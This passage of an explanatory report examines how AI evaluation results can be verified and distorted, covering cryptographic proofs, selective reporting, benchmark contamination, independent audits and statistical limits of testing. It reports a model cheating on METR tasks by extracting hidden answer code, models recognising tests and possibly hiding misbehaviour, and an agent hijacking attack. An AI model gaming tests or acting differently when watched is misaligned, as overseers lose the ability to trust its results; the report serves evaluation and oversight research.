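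A developer that runs the test in its own data centre has physical access to the machine, which is also a worry. noze's company blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes an NVIDIA document that excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from what the H100's protection covers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one of those systems could then leak the weights or the questions.

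### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and checking it doesn't require trust in any chip. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use one to prove a test score. (A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.)

1. The developer turns the model into a long list of equations that all hold only if the model carried out every step of its calculation correctly.
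2. It publishes a hash of the weights and a key for checking proofs.
3. It runs the test in the normal way and keeps each question and answer.
4. For each answer, it produces a proof that weights with the published hash turn that question into that answer.
5. It publishes all the proofs together, or makes a further proof that counts the correct answers and reveals only the score.
6. If a user later doubts which model produced an answer, the developer can prove that it came from weights with the same hash.

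The checker can verify the calculation without repeating all of it. Roughly, the developer encodes the calculation so that any error spreads through the encoding, and the checker tests the encoding at random points. A false calculation would almost certainly fail these tests. Random values mixed into the proof hide the model's weights.

In 2024, proving a claim this way was too slow to be practical for language models. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds, about 46 minutes, to prove a single step of a toy language model with 250,000 parameters. A model runs one such step for each token it writes, so proving a 100-token answer would have taken 77 hours on one machine, though several machines could have shared the work. Checking a proof took under three seconds.

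Proofs have become much faster since then. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, another system from 2024, at 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it reveals values from a path through the network instead of proving the whole calculation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a complete response from a 32-billion-parameter model and puts the chance of a false proof passing at about one in $10^{31}$, under the system's cryptographic assumptions. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token.

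| System | Parameters | Proving speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds per run | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |

The speeds aren't directly comparable because the systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices between possible words, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

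AISI's cyber tests allow 2.5 million tokens per task, which would take about 610 Sable proofs. At the published rate, those proofs would cost $39 and take 16 hours on one GPU, though longer texts would cost more. Forty such tasks would cost about $1,560, which is trivial for a developer. But they would need about 24,000 proofs, and Solberg estimates that Sable would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000. Sable is currently meant for models whose weights are already public.

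Sable also needs a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, and this version's top token matches the ordinary model's only 86.3% of the time. For the two newer models Solberg tried, the whole-number version's scores on two standard tests stay within two percentage points of the ordinary model's. A regulator would still have to make sure that the developer was serving the version used in its proofs.

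No developer in these papers has proved a safety score for its own leading closed model. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims to prove ordinary responses from closed models without revealing weights or hidden prompts. However, Song is an independent researcher, the headline timing is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the argument that the faster version keeps everything secret is incomplete. Proofs about training, which could show what a developer did to its model, are at an even earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives timings for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it adds up the times of separate operations on artificial data rather than proving a real training run.

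### What a valid proof leaves open

An attested test or a zero-knowledge proof can establish that a particular model gave particular outputs on a particular test, but not that the test measures the risk or that the elicitation was adequate. South and colleagues say that such a result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, an enclave could have correctly signed GPT-4 Turbo's first score on CyberSecEval 2, even though that score badly understated what the model could do with better tools.

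A valid proof of selected facts can still mislead a buyer. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who thinks they are buying a forklift. The seller truthfully proves that it can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, but it is actually an elephant. Similarly, a developer could prove that its model scored very well on the forty hacking puzzles, while the regulator failed to ask how the model did with better tools. This is partly why Stephenson and colleagues prefer enclaves to zero-knowledge proofs. An agent that can examine the whole invention may notice which questions to ask, whereas a buyer who sees only proofs has to think of them in advance.

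Hiding the test also means that outsiders can learn nothing from a proven score alone, as South and colleagues point out. Google's pilot therefore gives evidence to AVERI, which saw the questions and graded the answers, and to people who trust AVERI's judgement, which the enclave can't supply.

These methods also work poorly for some of the most relevant evidence. A proof of a model's calculations doesn't cover what happens when the model runs commands on a network. South and colleagues found that even proving that hidden computer code passed its tests would be much harder than proving the model wrote it. An enclave can run both the model and the network, so it suits realistic cyber tests better. Neither method can show that the participants in an uplift study were novices or that they tried hard, so the regulator needs people it trusts to be present during the study.

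### Can verification create misplaced trust?

Trask and colleagues hope that attestation will eventually work like the padlock icon in a web browser. The padlock shows that the connection is encrypted, but a fraudulent shop can have one too, and some customers will take it as a sign that the shop is honest. A developer that puts "cryptographically verified" next to a safety score may benefit from the same confusion.

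Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that a reported score is genuine, a 50% chance that the test measures the danger, and a 60% chance that the elicitation was adequate. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is 24%. A perfect proof that the score is genuine raises that only to 30%, so a regulator that saw the proof and relaxed its other checks could easily end up worse informed. If the other two chances were both 90%, the proof would help more, raising the total from 65% to 81%.

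The complexity of these systems adds to the concern because few regulators could check the cryptography or the enclave software themselves. They would rely on specialists, some of whom work for the companies involved. For example, Google employs many of the people behind *Double Blind Evals*, and the paper acknowledges that this requires trust in Google.

Enclaves still require less trust than the usual alternatives, a self-report or a test run under a contract. If the software is public and anyone can rebuild it exactly, one honest outsider can expose a substitution. Verification could also raise an audit's assurance level, a grade for how much the conclusion depends on trusting the company.

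A signed result can also help expose a poor test. In the system designed by Schnabl and colleagues, each answer can carry a signature linking it to the model and its audit score. If a model with an excellent safety score gives someone instructions for a break-in, that person can show the regulator that the audited model produced them. The developer couldn't blame a different version, and the auditor would have to explain why the test missed the problem.

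Proofs that lower the cost of disclosure would also make silence easier to interpret. If sealed testing cut that cost from 0.1 to 0.02, the silent group in the earlier disclosure model would shrink from the bottom 20% of developers to the bottom 4%. But this works only if the regulator or an independent evaluator chooses the test, because a developer could otherwise choose an easy test and prove a good score on it.

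## How can evaluation evidence be manipulated?

Most distortions of evaluation evidence involve no false statements. For example, a developer can choose an easy test and prove that its model got an excellent score on it. Most distortions can also happen by accident. If clumsy prompts give a model a low score on a hacking test, the score looks the same whether the developer chose those prompts on purpose or didn't know better. A regulator can seldom prove the motive, but it can often find the distortion, because each one enters at a particular point between the design of the test and the release of the model.

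Developers can inflate scores to impress customers or lower them to reassure a regulator. The best-documented cases involve inflated scores, because developers use public benchmarks mainly to advertise.

### Choosing the test

A developer with several tests of the same skill can report only the most favorable result, or stop reporting a test when its results become less favorable. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that developers had widely used to show progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave reasons that outsiders could check, with examples of faulty problems. Such evidence was useful because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could have made readers suspect that OpenAI dropped the test because it no longer made its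 models look good. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the test itself, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

This was probably an honest change. To catch a dishonest change, a regulator can compare a system card with the developer's earlier cards and ask about any test that has disappeared. The regulator can also choose the tests itself.

### Test questions in the training data

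The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public code repositories, and developers train models on public code. To see how much of the benchmark had leaked into training data, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to draw out details that could have come only from training. Each of the three models could reproduce the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems.

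OpenAI had first noticed signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden scoring tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

Test questions can end up in a model's training data by accident or because a developer put them there deliberately, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which happened. This contamination usually raises scores, so it is little use to a developer that wants a dangerous skill to look absent.

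Evaluators can check whether a model saw the test questions in training by questioning the model, as OpenAI did, or by writing new questions of the same difficulty and seeing whether the score falls. Test authors can also add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter the questions out of their training data, but this works only if developers do the filtering.

### Weak elicitation

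Weak elicitation can make a model look much less capable than it is, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo's first hacking scores. A more recent case involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created it, tested models in a deliberately plain harness (the software that connects a model to a test), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

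OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's low score to two features of that harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the record of play once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output as before.

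That is a developer's account of its own model, but the foundation's later results are consistent with it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's memory features. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness.

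Both results are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the other to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. A regulator worried about misuse should care more about the higher figure, since attackers are unlikely to choose the worse software. The numbers become misleading when people compare scores from different harnesses. OpenAI announced Astra with the 99.9% figure, and many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW had earlier made the same comparison itself. With both models on the same harness, the improvement was 55 points instead of 92.

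OpenAI had a strong incentive to investigate Sol's low score because it made the model look bad. A developer has less incentive to investigate a low score on a test of dangerous skills, because that result makes the developer look good. Such honest neglect is probably more common than deliberate underperformance, and it misleads regulators just as much. The best check is to give a second team the model, the developer's record of its settings and enough time to try to beat the reported score.

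### Picking the best of several versions

A company usually finishes development with several versions of a model that perform about equally well. If it tests all of them and publishes the best result, the published score will be too high even if every test was fair.

Take ten versions that are equally good, and let each score be the true score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the noise follows a normal distribution with density $\phi$ and cumulative probability $\Phi$, the highest of $n$ scores exceeds the true one by an average of

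$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

standard deviations. For $n=10$ this comes to 1.54, so the best score is about 3.1 points too high.

| Versions tested | Average error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

Most of the distortion comes from the first few extra versions. A developer that wanted a low score could publish the lowest of the ten, which would be 3.1 points too low on average. An error of that size could easily change the outcome near an alert level. If the true score is 2 points above the level, a single test will wrongly put the model below it 16% of the time. With ten versions, there is an 82% chance that at least one will put it below.

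Retesting the chosen version removes this error, because the noise in the new test is independent of the noise in the old one. If the versions differ in true skill, part of the advantage will remain in the retest. For example, if true skill varies between versions as much as the noise does, the best of ten will score about 4.4 points above the average version, and half of that lead will reflect true skill.

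### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their ratings. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%.

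*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies could test many versions privately and release only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Google had ten private models on the site in early 2025, while academic laboratories had none.

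The paper is inconsistent about how much testing multiple versions of a model helps. In a summary, Singh and colleagues report that testing ten versions adds about 100 points in a simulation, but in the main text they report that testing twenty adds about 50. In a real experiment, they submitted the same model twice under different names, and it got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine in between.

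Arena replied that the simulated gain came from a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the true effect at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this shrinks as new votes come in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes up random error in the ratings with real differences between versions. The note also argues that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help a company find its best version.

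Arena seems to be right about the simulation. It also correctly objected that the confidence intervals of the two identical models overlap. Those intervals extend about 21 points either side. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But a company benefits from this noise when it picks the best result. At that noise level, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points too high, which is twice Arena's estimate but far below 100. Arena's estimate and this one could both be right if the models in the experiment had collected far fewer than 3,000 votes.

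In its first public response, Arena said that it published only the score of the model a company released. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought this missed the main point, because a company could still use the scores to choose which model to release, and nobody else would see the disappointing scores.

Each version a company tests privately also collects prompts from visitors, which the company can train on. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI model, so the result doesn't show what would happen on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores correlate 98.6% with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on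 Arena data.

Neither side was neutral. Arena was defending its own product. The paper openly states that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes models that compete on the leaderboard and began the study after suspecting that its models were getting too few contests.

The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If one version is best at mathematics and another at programming, a table that takes the top score from each shows results that no single model achieved. If LeCun is right, this would be deceit. But his word alone isn't enough to establish it, because he was leaving to start a rival company and has said he had almost nothing to do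 with Meta's language models after the first Llama. A regulator could prevent the problem by requiring every score in a report to come from one identified version.

### Choosing how to score

METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol often cheated, and did so more than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

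| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

A developer could have used the first row to reassure a regulator and the last to impress investors. METR published all three and said that none was a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is its standard method, so it didn't pick the rule to suit the result. But that rule isn't obviously the cautious one, because a model that breaks into the scoring system fails the assigned task while showing some hacking skill, which a regulator concerned about cyberattacks would want to know about.

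METR concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. Its own measurement was unreliable, so it based this independent conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had reported for its own model.

Scoring rules can also be wrong by accident. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the automatic tests rejected correct solutions for trivial reasons, such as not using a function name that the problem never mentioned. Others checked for features that weren't requested. These roughly 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. A score much above that would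 be a reason to suspect contamination.

Evaluators can set the scoring rule before the test to guard against choosing one that gives a convenient result. If another rule would also have been reasonable, the report should give the result under that rule too. Reading transcripts of individual runs catches both cheating and correct answers marked as wrong, but it takes a lot of skilled labour.

### Publishing only some of the tests

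*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publishes one test but may have run others in secret. The sender commits to the first test in advance, and everyone sees the result. It can then run more tests, up to a limit only it knows, and choose which results to show, but it can't falsify them.

In their main example, the receiver has three possible responses. An AI regulator, for instance, could refuse a release, allow a limited one or allow a full one. The developer values these outcomes at 0, 2 and 3, respectively. The regulator allows a limited release once it is one-third sure that the model is safe, and a full release once it is two-thirds sure.

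If a published test leaves the regulator exactly one-third sure that a model is safe, and the regulator allows a limited release, a developer that can run another test has an incentive to do so secretly. It can disclose a result that proves the model is safe and get a full release, or withhold one that proves the model is dangerous and hope to keep the limited release.

A sensible regulator will expect this. Suppose half of developers can run the extra test. Of six models in this position, two are safe and four are dangerous. One of the safe models will come with proof, leaving one safe model among the five whose developers stay silent. The regulator is then only 20% sure that any one of those five is safe and refuses them all, including the safe one, whose developer never ran the extra test and hid nothing. To avoid this, the published test would have to be convincing enough to leave the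 regulator 50% sure.

Dai and colleagues prove that the sender (here, a developer) would do better if it could promise to run no secret tests, provided that the receiver (a regulator) is sufficiently unsure how many tests the developer can run and the developer stands to gain from selective disclosure after its best public test. The problem disappears if the regulator knows the number. A developer known to be able to run exactly three extra tests can show three results, even useless ones, to prove that it has hidden nothing. The problem also does not arise when the regulator only approves or rejects and the public test is enough for approval, because the developer then has nothing more to gain.

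*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) reaches a conclusion more favourable to the sender. In its model all the tests are private, yet the sender can often do as well as if it had promised to disclose everything. In one example, adapted here to make the sender an AI developer, a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the regulator approves it if it is at least 75% sure that the model is safe. Safe models always pass the test, and dangerous ones pass 20% of the time. A pass on a single test would make the regulator 83% sure. But if developers can run two tests on average, and some can run many more, a third of those with dangerous models will get at least one pass to show. The regulator allows for this, so a pass makes it exactly 75% sure, which is still enough for approval.

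The two papers differ mainly over what the receiver may believe when it sees something unexpected. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, a regulator may distrust a developer that unexpectedly produces proof of safety, which removes the developer's incentive to look for such proof. Dai and colleagues require the receiver to accept proof. Their assumption seems closer to real regulation, since an agency that ignored conclusive evidence would probably lose in court.

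In both models, the receiver correctly works out how much evidence might be missing. The experiments on silence showed that real readers often don't, so many would take the single pass at face value. Dai and colleagues mention the drug company GSK, which, according to legal filings, concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers. Doctors had no reason to suspect that these trials existed, so they could not have allowed for them.

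### Releasing a different model from the one tested

Developers update their models often, so a safety report can go out of date without anyone intending it. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a version on Arena's leaderboard matched the one the company offered to the public. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) describe a deliberate change in another industry, where HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a later software update.

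Comparing the hashes of the tested and released models would expose a substitution. Without hashes, an evaluator can repeat some of the tests on the public service and look for differences larger than random variation. That would catch a large change in ability but could easily miss a small change in behaviour.

### When the model recognises the test

All these checks assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use. The best-known counterexample is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers installed that software, but Kovařík and colleagues point out that similar behaviour can develop without anyone planning it. In one experiment with evolving computer programs, researchers tried to prevent fast replication by checking the rate at particular times, but the programs evolved to replicate quickly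 at all other times.

Language models' written reasoning sometimes includes statements that they are probably being tested, and METR observed substantial reasoning of this kind in Sol. This makes Sol's results harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that Sol performed differently as a result.

Kovařík and colleagues therefore treat testing as a game between an evaluator and a model. In their example, a company plans to use a coding assistant 10,000 times, but first runs it through 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes deliberately insecure code in them. The company initially sees a 50% chance that the model is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developer didn't intend. If a misaligned model misbehaved 1% of the time regardless of the situation, passing every test would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000.

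If a misaligned model could always tell tests from real use, it would pass all 1,000 tests, as a good model would, and the suspicion would stay at 50%. The tests would then be no more informative than an assurance of safety from a developer that would give it whether or not the model was safe. Even if there were only a 10% chance that a misaligned model could recognise the tests, the suspicion would still be 9% after a perfect record, and another thousand tests would hardly reduce it. The evaluator would do better to spend the money on making the tests resemble real use.

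A drop in observed misbehaviour can also be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it might become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in a conventional test before release.

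### Defences

Drug regulators deal with selective reporting partly by having companies register trials before running them. An AI developer could similarly register the test, model version, software settings, scoring rule and number of runs. Any change it made after seeing the results would then be visible. Registration needs enforcement, though. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only about 41% of clinical trials required to report results did so within the one-year limit.

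Sealed questions protect against contamination, but they are expensive because experts have to write new ones as the old ones leak or become too easy. Outsiders can't see the questions, so someone other than their writers should review them.

An evaluator should also choose which version of a model it tests. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one, whose name suggests fewer safeguards. Testing these is better than testing an early version, but OpenAI still chose what METR received. After release, an evaluator can compare the version customers are using with the one it tested.

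Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena accepted only part of this. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) still lets companies test several versions privately, and the site sends them the results without publishing those of unreleased models. If a company releases a model it tested this way, the site marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This deals well with the random error, but readers still can't see how many versions scored worse.

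Publishing all runs is riskier when the evaluation tests dangerous skills, but the analysis by Dai and colleagues suggests that much of the harm comes from not knowing how many tests were run. A developer could publish that number without revealing secrets, and an auditor could check it against the developer's internal records.

None of these measures does much about weak elicitation. A developer can register a weak set-up, follow it exactly, publish every run and still badly underestimate its model's capabilities. The regulator needs people who will try hard to get a higher score, and they are more likely to do so if the developer isn't paying them.

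## What can an independent evaluator establish, and what compromises its independence?

A team trying to beat a developer's reported score can test some claims using only the public product. Other claims require a version with the safeguards off, access to the model's internals, or access to the developer's records and staff. The developer usually decides which of these the team gets.

### What each kind of access can confirm

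An evaluator with access to the public product can find out what customers are able to do with it and try to break its safeguards. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI had a working attack, so OpenAI didn't have to trust its judgement that the flaws could be exploited.

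A failed attack on the public product is harder to interpret, because the model may have refused to do something it is able to do. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing a version without safeguards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend using such versions to estimate the worst case, in which the safeguards fail.

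Access to a model's internals allows stronger tests. The evaluator might read the model's private reasoning, see the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, or train it further on hacking tasks. These tests can show that a model suspected it was being tested or deliberately did badly, but not that it never does either, because its written reasoning may leave things out.

To find out whether a developer ran ten tests and published only the best one, an evaluator needs the developer's logs and decision records, and probably some staff to explain them. Access to the model isn't enough, however extensive it is. An evaluator can also use records of the company's computing use to find undisclosed training runs.

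An accurate audit of a model can still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may use a riskier model internally, connect the audited model to new tools after the audit, or have security too weak to protect the weights. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training instead of just before release.

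Most evaluators have far less access than this. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 the majority had only the access ordinary customers have, and that assessments were one-off.

### The four assurance levels

Because audits differ so much, Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels. The dates in the table are estimates they made in January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that heavy investment begins soon.

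| Level | Typical length | What auditors still take on trust | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | That the areas they sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | That their monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
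| 4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has a method of cheating unknown to the experts who designed the checks | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors run their own tests on several versions of one system, read some internal documents and interview a few key people. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. They would miss a skill that appears only under sophisticated elicitation, and anything the company chose to hide.

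Level 2 auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own evaluations and check that the model they tested is the one the public gets. They also interview staff in several departments to see whether the company follows its written policies. These checks could reveal that a developer published only its best results, which a level 1 audit would probably miss.

At level 3, auditors can examine any system or decision and watch major training runs as they happen. Level 4 adds unannounced inspections, logs that reveal tampering, rewards for whistleblowers and several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers. Brundage and colleagues borrowed level 4 from arms control, and think the US and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI.

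Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to find fraud. A level 1 audit may help a great deal if a regulator and a developer disagree about how to interpret a test, but it will help much less if the regulator suspects the developer of lying.

In January 2026, audits reached level 1 at most, because evaluators got only short periods of access to a model, under contracts negotiated case by case, and no access to the company behind it. Few audits reached even level 1. According to the proposal, one of the first was METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage work.

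The top two levels need tools that nobody has finished building. Level 3 requires a full account of the company's computing, backed by cryptographic proof of how it trained its models, but researchers haven't yet produced such a proof for a real training run of a large language model. Level 4 requires attestation across entire data centres, but the enclaves in the Google pilot covered a single GPU. Specialists are also scarce. A level 3 audit would occupy many of them for years, and CNBC (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

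Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would be paid, or at least consulted, if governments demanded deeper audits. That doesn't make the levels less useful as a description, but I would be more cautious about the costs and dates, which Brundage and colleagues themselves describe as very uncertain.

### What do 300 failed attempts prove?

Suppose an evaluator gets the model without safeguards and has it attempt a realistic break-in 300 times, and it fails every time. If the model succeeds with probability $r$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures is $(1-r)^{300}$. The usual upper limit on $r$ is the value at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

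$$(1-r)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. For other large numbers of attempts $n$, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

Even a 1% success rate may be too high for a dangerous skill. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would pass this test, with no successes in 300 attempts, about 74% of the time, since $0.999^{300}\approx0.74$.

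| True success rate | Chance of passing 300 attempts | Clean attempts needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 30,000 |

If the evaluator initially thought it equally likely that the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts or never, then after 300 failures the evaluator should be only 57% confident that the model never succeeds.

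The acceptable success rate depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If one try in a thousand succeeds, someone who can run the model 3,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. If the developer's monitoring reliably closes an account after 20 tries, and the attacker can't open another, the chance falls to 2%. So an evaluator judging whether 300 failed attempts are reassuring has to examine the monitoring as well as the model.

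The calculation is also valid only if the 300 attempts are independent, and they may not be. If the evaluator tried 30 different set-ups ten times each, and the model's success depends entirely on the set-up, there were effectively only 30 trials, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. Repeating one prompt 300 times would provide almost no evidence about other prompts. However many attempts there are, the limit applies only to the sort of set-up the evaluator tried, so it wouldn't have prevented the mistake about GPT-4 Turbo's hacking skills.

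Trials with people are even smaller. In the RAND study, about 78 participants had access to AI. If none of 78 people completed an attack, the upper limit on their success rate would be nearly 4%.

### From the test to the real world

Evaluators often don't have time for thousands of attempts. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology skills, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra before its release, but got four. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) takes these figures from SecureBio's disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions in which evaluators work. According to the standard, independent evaluations often need at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

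Realistic tests can also be expensive. One evaluator told Axios that his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to test responsibly whether models can exploit them. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, about as much as an entire audit at one of the lower assurance levels.

Evaluators who get more access also have more material to review. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reviewed OpenAI's records after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. They had six days on site in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described in their report as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

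Even a thorough test may not predict what a model does elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that more things can change the result with each step from a model to a complete system, and then to several systems working together. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in contexts where the models believe nobody is watching.

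These people still see value in evaluation. Conrad Stosz, who heads governance at the evaluator Transluce, counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat on tasks, they don't do it to pursue some long-term goal. If Selsam is right, though, such evidence will become less convincing as models get better at recognising tests.

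Results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every audit should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safeguard settings, and expire when one of them changes materially.

### When the audited company chooses and pays

An evaluator with good access and plenty of time may still have reasons to be lenient with the developer. The simplest problem is that the developer chooses the evaluator. Suppose five evaluators could do the job, and each has an 80% chance of catching a particular danger. If the developer can consult all five before hiring one, there is a 67% chance that at least one will miss it. The developer can then hire that evaluator without anyone having to lie.

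The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of a field experiment there in 2013. The state of Gujarat already required certain industrial plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm, but each plant chose its auditor and paid it. The researchers, working with the state regulator, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, they changed several things at once:

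- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
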